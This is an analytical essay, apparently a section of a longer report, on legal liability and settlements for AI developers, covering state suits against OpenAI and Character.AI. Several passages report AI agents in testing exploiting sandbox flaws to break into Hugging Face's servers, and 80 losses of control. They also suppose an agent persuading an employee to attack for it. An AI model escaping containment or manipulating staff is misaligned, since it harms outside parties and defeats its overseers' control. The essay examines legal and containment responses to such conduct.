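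### Blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot blame its agents for the attack on Hugging Face. It cannot blame a user either, because no user told the agents to attack.

AB 316 does not make developers automatically liable. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault. OpenAI can't argue that the agents were responsible instead of the company, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted that they would find unknown flaws in the sandbox. Both arguments rely on the agents' unexpected behaviour, so a judge will have to prevent OpenAI from using the second to revive the first. The sensible distinction is between who is responsible for the agents,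 which AB 316 settles, and what a careful developer would have expected them to do.

OpenAI might also argue that AB 316 does not apply because it refers to harm to "the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but the plaintiff in California's suit is the People of the State. The state can answer that a public nuisance, if it proves one, harms the People by definition.

Even without such a statute, a court would probably refuse to let a developer shift its liability to software that cannot be sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law* (August 2026) reported a similar view from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court said that under the federal hacking law, a person, not the AI agent, gains access to a computer. It can still be hard to decide which person gained access.

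### Free speech

The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as statutes. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a court exercises government power when it awards damages over something a newspaper published. Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE, applies that principle to AI developers. Developers face nearly 100 liability cases, by one tracker's count.

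In his main precedent, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Other courts have rejected claims that Dungeons & Dragons or an Ozzy Osbourne song led to a suicide.

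Tone's practical argument is that liability would make chatbots much less useful. A developer cannot review every answer the way a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it, so it would have to block whole subjects, probably including medical questions. The risk is real, because a developer gains little from one more useful answer and may lose millions over a dangerous one.

The comparison with a book has limits, though, because an encyclopedia gives every reader the same page, while a chatbot responds to what a particular person has just told it. Tone also compares a chatbot with a stranger giving advice, citing a 1959 Pennsylvania case about a man who drowned after another man taunted him into jumping into a water-filled trench. The court held that the man who taunted him was not liable, but it relied on the judgement of "an adult in full possession of all his mental faculties",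 which does not describe a suicidal 16-year-old.

Character.AI made the free-speech argument in *Garcia*. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), it compared its chatbots with the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. WUFT (2025) reports that Judge Conway was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". In her view, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech.

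Conway also found that Character.AI could assert its users' right to *receive* speech, so the company may not need to show that a chatbot has anything to express. A developer could therefore argue that a court order barring its model from discussing a subject would violate the rights of millions of people who want to read about it.

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that a higher court should review the decision. In July 2025 Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal, and the settlement then ended the case. *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's provisional ruling. It does not bind the judges hearing the states' suits, although they may find it persuasive.

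Conway also held that Character.AI's app could be a product where the claim concerned a defect in the app, such as a missing age check, rather than the ideas it expressed. The Netflix court was stricter. The girl's family said their complaint was about the algorithm that recommended the series, but the court replied, "Without the content, there would be no claim." Many of Florida's design claims could reach a jury under Conway's test but would fail under the Netflix court's, because a missing age check does little harm if the chatbot writes nothing dangerous.

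A judge may soon have to choose between these approaches in the university shooting cases. OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's *conduct*. No ruling on OpenAI's requests to dismiss the suits had been reported by early December 2026.

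Even Tone accepts that courts distinguish between explaining how people rob banks and coaching someone through robbing a particular bank. The crucial evidence is therefore what the gunman told ChatGPT. Asking when the student union is busiest is ordinary unless he had already explained why he wanted to know.

Other claims are easier for the states. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so OpenAI cannot use it to defend a false claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It also does not give an agent a right to break into a computer. Tone says the Hugging Face attack falls under ordinary tort law because it concerns an AI system's actions rather than its speech.

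### Section 230

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects online services from claims that would treat them as the publisher or speaker of information that came from somebody else. It does not protect a company that is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

OpenAI invoked Section 230 in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit. A developer could argue that a model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. But ChatGPT composed the sentences that Adam Raine read, so on any ordinary reading OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

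No US appeals court appears to have decided the issue. A Munich court reached a similar conclusion under German law in 2026, after Google's AI summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. It held that the summaries were Google's own content rather than a list of search results, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims In Its AI Overviews* (2026).

Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that Section 230 protects it because a young woman was addicted to other people's posts, not to its platforms. OpenAI lacks this defence when a teenager becomes attached to ChatGPT, because OpenAI made ChatGPT.

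The defence is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, because somebody else wrote the words. Character.AI could also point out that users create many of its characters. If a user instructed a character to encourage self-harm, the company could say that the harmful content came from that user. This is at best a partial defence, because the company's own model would still have written the replies.

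Section 230 has also become less useful for ending cases early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* that early dismissal was the law's main benefit, because a company can spend a great deal defeating even a weak case. In that circuit, a company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 will now usually have to wait until the case ends to appeal. By then, the plaintiff may have obtained the company's internal messages and testing logs.

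### Federal law and the December 2025 order

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome and make states with those laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

The executive order does not override any state law by itself, because it only instructs the president's own officials. The Constitution gives federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, and a federal agency can override state law if Congress has given it that power. The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but it needs a legal ground that would exist without the order, such as a conflict with a federal statute.

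General consumer laws would also be strange targets for an order about AI regulation, because laws like Florida's FDUTPA and California's UCL apply to hotels and pizza as well as chatbots. The order's plan for federal legislation would leave state child safety laws in place, which would preserve much of the states' claims.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework to prevent "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations" (quoted in Rinkerman). Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model.

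A statute on those lines would affect the current suits differently. Florida would probably keep its claims about advertising and lose much of its case over the shooting. California's suit would be harder to classify, because it uses general laws to challenge how OpenAI develops its models. The parties would dispute whether that is regulation of development or ordinary law enforcement.

Congress has not passed a statute that pre-empts state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The White House accord that developers signed in September 2026 does not pre-empt state law either, because its commitments are voluntary. So as of early December 2026, pre-emption is mainly a future risk for the states, and OpenAI cannot use it as a defence against their consumer claims.

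### Why Florida's case returned to state court

Federal courts can hear a lawsuit between citizens of different states, which is how a private plaintiff such as Joshi can sue OpenAI there. A state does not count as a citizen for this purpose, so OpenAI needed another legal basis for moving Florida's case to federal court. It relied on the fourth count, which cites COPPA, the federal children's privacy law.

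A state claim can belong in federal court if it contains a federal issue that meets four conditions. The *Memorandum Order and Opinion* (2025) in New York's suit over a data breach sets them out. The case must necessarily raise the issue, the parties must actually dispute it, it must be substantial, and a federal court must be able to resolve it without upsetting the division of work between federal and state courts that Congress approved.

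OpenAI argued that applying COPPA to "artificial intelligence research services" was a novel question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling* (2026). Florida called the move "preposterous". According to Breckenridge, the state said COPPA was only one of several theories behind its consumer claims and that others concerned testing, warnings and reliability. If a court could find for Florida without interpreting COPPA, the case did not necessarily raise the federal issue.

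Precedent favoured returning Florida's suit against OpenAI to state court. The "mere presence of a federal issue" in a state claim is not enough to give a federal court jurisdiction, as a federal court in Florida repeated in *Aaron J. West, M.D., P.A. v. Drago* (2025). In September 2026, Judge Aileen Cannon held that she had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law and that complete pre-emption did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

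Complete pre-emption applies when Congress has taken over a subject so thoroughly that courts treat any claim about it as federal from the start. Very few statutes have this effect. Ordinary pre-emption is a defence that a state judge can consider, so OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that COPPA overrides the fourth count. COPPA forbids states to impose liability that is inconsistent with it. The argument looks weak if Florida is only enforcing the same rules as COPPA. The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that COPPA does not pre-empt state claims over conduct it already prohibits.

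Cannon did not decide whether OpenAI broke Florida law, whether its safeguards were adequate or whether the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. The state court can decide all of these, including the federal defences. Orders like hers generally cannot be appealed, so the case will probably stay in state court. Another judge could still keep a different state's case in federal court if its complaint depended more heavily on federal law.

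Florida had good reason to sue under state law alone. When it earlier brought a COPPA claim against Meta, a federal judge held that the Florida court lacked jurisdiction because COPPA generally requires a state to sue where the defendant is located. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reports that the judge told Florida to refile somewhere appropriate, such as northern California. New Mexico kept its state-law case against Meta in its own state and won both judgments there.

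### Can one state restrict development in another?

Florida's courts clearly have power over how OpenAI treats Floridians, because the company offers ChatGPT in the state and the claims about teenagers concern people who used it there. Uthmeier's request to halt new models is different, because OpenAI develops them elsewhere. He argues that the company has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Even if it has, that is not a reason for a judge in Highlands County to regulate the technology for the whole country.

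A court can order a defendant within its jurisdiction to act outside the state, so distance is not a complete defence. The Constitution imposes two further limits, one of which comes from the Due Process Clause. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish BMW to change conduct that was lawful in other states. OpenAI can argue that training a model is lawful in California and that Florida may penalise only what affects Floridians. Florida would answer that it wants to prevent harm to its residents from the next model, not to punish OpenAI for training it.

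The Commerce Clause is the other limit. Courts read it as restricting how far states can burden interstate trade. The Supreme Court gave states some more freedom in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs. Most of those pigs lived in other states, but the effect on out-of-state farmers was not enough to invalidate the law.

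That decision gives Florida limited help. California regulated only the pork sold within its borders, so a farmer could keep using small pens for pigs sold elsewhere. The equivalent for Florida would be a ban on offering unapproved models to Floridians. An order against *developing* a model would also stop OpenAI from developing it for customers in other states, and it would replace California's decision, in SB 53, to let developers write and follow their own frameworks.

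Orders from different states could also conflict. Florida might approve an assessor that a California judge considered unqualified, or one state might require a test that another had stopped. OpenAI could argue that only Congress can sensibly set conditions on the development of a product used in every state. Florida can reply that Congress has set none, and that OpenAI chose to offer the same model nationwide rather than make a separate one for Florida.

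No court has ruled on this part of Florida's motion. The legally safest order for Florida to seek would require approval before OpenAI offers a new model to people in the state, without restricting development. That order would not protect anyone from an agent that escapes during testing, the danger Florida cites to justify a halt. California is better placed to address that danger because OpenAI has its headquarters there.

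An individual defendant from another state can also contest the court's jurisdiction. A Florida court does not gain jurisdiction over Sam Altman just because his company does business in the state. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway accepted jurisdiction over Character.AI's two founders because the plaintiff alleged that the company was their alter ego, with no real independence from them. That would be hard to show for a company as large as OpenAI. Florida would do better to prove that Altman personally directed misleading statements at people in the state.

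## What courts and settlements can require

A state that gets past those defences can ask a court to order the developer to pay a penalty, change its conduct, or both. But OpenAI may settle before any jury reaches a verdict on an AI model. Bernard and Hendrix counted similar claims in nine state courts in October 2026, and a claim in Texas has since brought the total to ten, so one agreement with all the states could save the company a lot of litigation. Meta reached such an agreement in August. It settled with 52 attorneys general less than ten days into a trial due to run through October, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

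If the AI cases go the same way, the first detailed list of "reasonable controls" for a chatbot will come from settlement negotiations or from a judge ruling on a request for a temporary order like Florida's. Other developers will probably treat that list as the standard, because departing from it would expose them to lawsuits.

### Counting violations

The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation under FDUTPA and $2,500 for each violation under the UCL, so the total depends on how the court counts violations.

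Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical chatbot company, repeats in five places its false promise of a month's testing. In each of the two states, 200,000 users see the promise, and each has 50 conversations with the chatbot over the year.

| What the court counts | Violations in each state | Maximum under FDUTPA | Maximum under the UCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 5 | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Users who saw the promise | 200,000 | $2 billion | $500 million |
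| Conversations | 10 million | $100 billion | $25 billion |

Larkfield's conduct is the same in every row, but the last total is two million times the first. The middle total also depends on proof that people saw the promise. If web records show that only 4,000 Floridians opened the page, that maximum falls from $2 billion to $40 million.

In some cases about false statements, California courts have rejected the lowest possible count of violations. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the misrepresentations, not one for each separate misrepresentation. In a later case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, a judge counted individual communications, such as brochures. He found about 275,000 violations of the UCL and the state's false advertising law and set the penalty at $1,250 each, or $344 million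 in total. An appeals court cut this to $302 million because the state had not proved what the company's salespeople told doctors.

Counting each conversation as a separate violation is hard to justify for an advertising claim, since a false promise usually deceives a customer once. It makes more sense if the state argues that each dangerous answer was an unfair practice, but then only the conversations with dangerous answers would count.

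The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. At $10,000 per user, the maximum penalty would be $20 billion for two million users, or $200 million for 20,000 children under 13. A court could impose less. California requires judges to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the company can afford, and the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. A working filter could therefore reduce the penalty for each violation, even if the company's advertising was still false. OpenAI still has to consider the maximum when it decides whether to settle.

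### Why "reasonable" is too vague for an order

An injunction must be clear enough for the company to know what to do. Federal judges must describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and may not do so by referring to another document. Florida state courts have a similar rule. A Highlands County judge who wanted OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework would therefore have to copy the relevant commitments into the order.

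In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this principle to safety controls. LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had a file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file with personal information about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information, and LabMD asked the court to cancel the order.

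Writing for the court in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Tjoflat (2018) assumed that LabMD had been negligent but still found the FTC's order unenforceable. He imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of breaking the order by leaving out a measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need *x*, and the FTC's expert disagrees. Nothing in the order shows which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a breach by clear and convincing evidence, which contempt requires. If the judge ordered LabMD to add *x* anyway, the FTC could return to demand *y* and then *z*, until the court was managing the business.

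The long order required risk assessments, regular testing and an outside assessment every two years for 20 years, but it repeatedly used words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" without defining them. Tjoflat wrote that a narrow order to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs could have been easy to enforce.

Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements contained similar wording. The FTC has since written more specific orders that require measures such as encryption and yearly staff training. State judges in Florida and California do not have to follow the ruling, but they would face the same practical problem.

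For example, this term would probably fail:

> Larkfield must maintain reasonable safeguards to stop its AI agents from harming others during testing.

This one might pass:

> Before any test in which an AI agent tries to break into a computer, Larkfield must block the agent's internet access and switch on software that records every connection the agent attempts. If the software detects a connection to a computer outside the test, Larkfield must stop the test within 30 minutes. Larkfield may not restart it until its head of security has recorded the cause and the repair in writing. Larkfield must keep these records for five years.

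A judge could check the second term against Larkfield's logs without deciding what a reasonable laboratory would do. The deadline also looks practical, because OpenAI already sets a similar one for its own staff. But such a precise term covers only dangers somebody has thought of. It might miss, for example, an agent that persuades an employee to carry out an attack for it. The order could partly address this by requiring Larkfield to report any new kind of escape and letting either side ask the judge to amend the terms.

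A term about a chatbot's answers usually needs a permitted failure rate, since no filter catches everything and a court can't hold a company in contempt for failing to do the impossible. Suppose an order lets Larkfield's filter miss 2% of dangerous requests, and an auditor tests it with 1,000 of them. A filter with a long-run miss rate of exactly 2% would, by chance, miss more than 20 in about 44% of audits. If the order set the threshold for a breach at more than 30 misses, that filter would fail about 1% of audits, while one that misses 4% would fail about 94%. The auditor would also have to keep the requests secret, or Larkfield could train its filter on them.

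A court order or settlement can also make "reasonable" specific by naming an accepted technical standard. Wyndham's 2015 settlement with the FTC, for example, required yearly audits against the payment card industry's security rules. AI developers have no equivalent standard for containing dangerous agents. The minimum standards due in January 2027 under the White House accord might provide one, if they are precise enough for an auditor to determine that a company has failed to meet them.

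### Texas and Pieces Technologies

In September 2024, Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI software helps hospitals with clinical documentation. The Texas Attorney General presented it as a response to false and misleading claims about the company's products (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

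The dispute was over how often the software invented information, or "hallucinated". Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same threshold. Texas called the company's figures "likely inaccurate". A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate, because doing so with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 documents without a single severe error.

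Pieces paid no civil penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World (2024). For five years, whenever the company advertises a performance figure for its AI, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes the clause, which covers "the method, procedure, or any other process" behind the number. Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the advertising, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). If it doesn't hire one, the attorney general's office has to detect any breach itself.

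The disclosure clause is specific enough to enforce because a court can check whether an advertisement includes the explanation. But the clause doesn't set a maximum error rate. It helps hospitals that know how to judge the company's method more than patients who never see the advertisement.

The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that the attorney general's announcement misrepresented the agreement. The two sides negotiated the terms before Texas asked a court to approve them in late August 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024). Other developers can learn from the settlement how to advertise a safety figure, but because there was no trial, it didn't establish whether the disputed figure matched the software's true error rate.

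### Meta and the states

Reports put the maximum payment in Meta's settlement at $17 billion to $18 billion, with $12 billion guaranteed. The California Attorney General says the states would receive up to $17 billion over ten years. That averages up to $1.7 billion a year, or about 3% of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists changes Meta must make, including a two-hour daily limit for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram combined, a block from midnight to 6 am, and hidden "like" counts by default. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set level of accuracy. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the settlement also bars false, misleading or deceptive statements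 about safety features. The law already prohibits such statements, but a company that breaks a court order can also face contempt proceedings.

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to the company's staff, systems and raw data. Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding. Only the courts and the participating governments can enforce the terms, most of which last ten years. A parent who discovers a breach can complain to an attorney general but gains no new right to sue.

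A state may have to give something up to get a safeguard, as the age checks show. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* reports that the attorneys general released their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for a model that detects children under 13. Meta's duty to develop the model and begin testing it within a year depends on this release. Florida may face a similar problem with OpenAI. The state wants better age checks and wants OpenAI to stop collecting young children's data without parental consent, but a system that recognises children may need examples of how children write.

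Newsday reports that the states will receive about $5.3 billion of Meta's payment only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar features, including a one-hour daily limit, and together pay the same amount. The states therefore have a large financial incentive to seek these terms from two companies that did not negotiate them. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) calls the terms a "new industry standard", although no court has ruled that reasonable care requires them.

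### Character.AI and OpenAI

No state had announced a settlement of its claims against Character.AI or OpenAI by early December 2026. The bankruptcy court may instead set the terms for Character.AI. The company planned to auction its platform on 1 December, along with private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale because it included no safeguards for those users, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) reports that the court had already appointed a monitor to review the proposed transfer of chats and personal data.

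A bankruptcy judge can approve a sale on conditions. If the judge required any buyer to keep Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, a voluntary safeguard would become compulsory without anyone proving that the company had broken the law. Such a condition could be more useful to the states than a penalty, because a bankrupt company may have little money to pay one.

OpenAI made commitments to California and Delaware in October 2025, when the two states allowed its restructuring to go ahead. This is the closest it has come to a settlement with a state. The commitments preserved a safety committee with the power to halt a release, and involved no penalty or admission of fault.

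### Proof and speed

One objection to settlements is that they create standards without public proof. Meta's trial ended in its second week, so jurors never ruled on the states' evidence. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. JURIST reports that there will be public summaries, but parents won't be able to check them against the data. The public could lose more in an AI case, where the two sides still disagree about basic facts. If OpenAI settled without admitting anything, the public might never learn how long it tested GPT-4o or how many of its 80 losses of control harmed outsiders.

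The US Supreme Court held in 1986 that a court order agreed in a settlement may grant broader relief than the court could have awarded after a trial. For example, Florida wants to restrict ChatGPT's use of "I". That restriction might violate the First Amendment if a judge imposed it, but OpenAI could accept it to end the case. Smaller developers might then feel they had to copy the restriction, even though no court had tested it and OpenAI could afford it more easily than they could.

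Supporters of settlements reply that people need protection before the litigation ends. The states that sued Meta in 2023 waited almost three years even for an agreement. New Mexico won its case, but Meta plans to appeal. AI models change much faster than these lawsuits progress. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for less than two years, so a verdict on its safeguards may arrive long after people have stopped using it.

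A trial might not produce better terms than a settlement. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers Meta's multistate settlement weaker than what his own state has obtained, according to Fortune (2026). Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, objects that the settlement doesn't restrict infinite scrolling, but the New Mexico judge didn't restrict it either. Calvert (2026) notes more generally in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted.

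I think the reply about speed is persuasive for safeguards that are cheap and easy to check, such as monitoring agents during tests. There is little reason to wait years for a jury to confirm that a laboratory should monitor them. The reply is less persuasive for a burdensome or disputed measure, such as banning teenagers from ChatGPT, because evidence about benefits and harms should affect that decision.

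The states could also make publication a condition of settling. The 1998 tobacco settlement required cigarette companies to put millions of pages of internal documents online. An agreement with OpenAI could require it to publish its GPT-4o testing records and a list of every loss of control, without requiring it to admit liability. OpenAI would resist because families suing it could use the records, so the states might have to accept a smaller payment in return.
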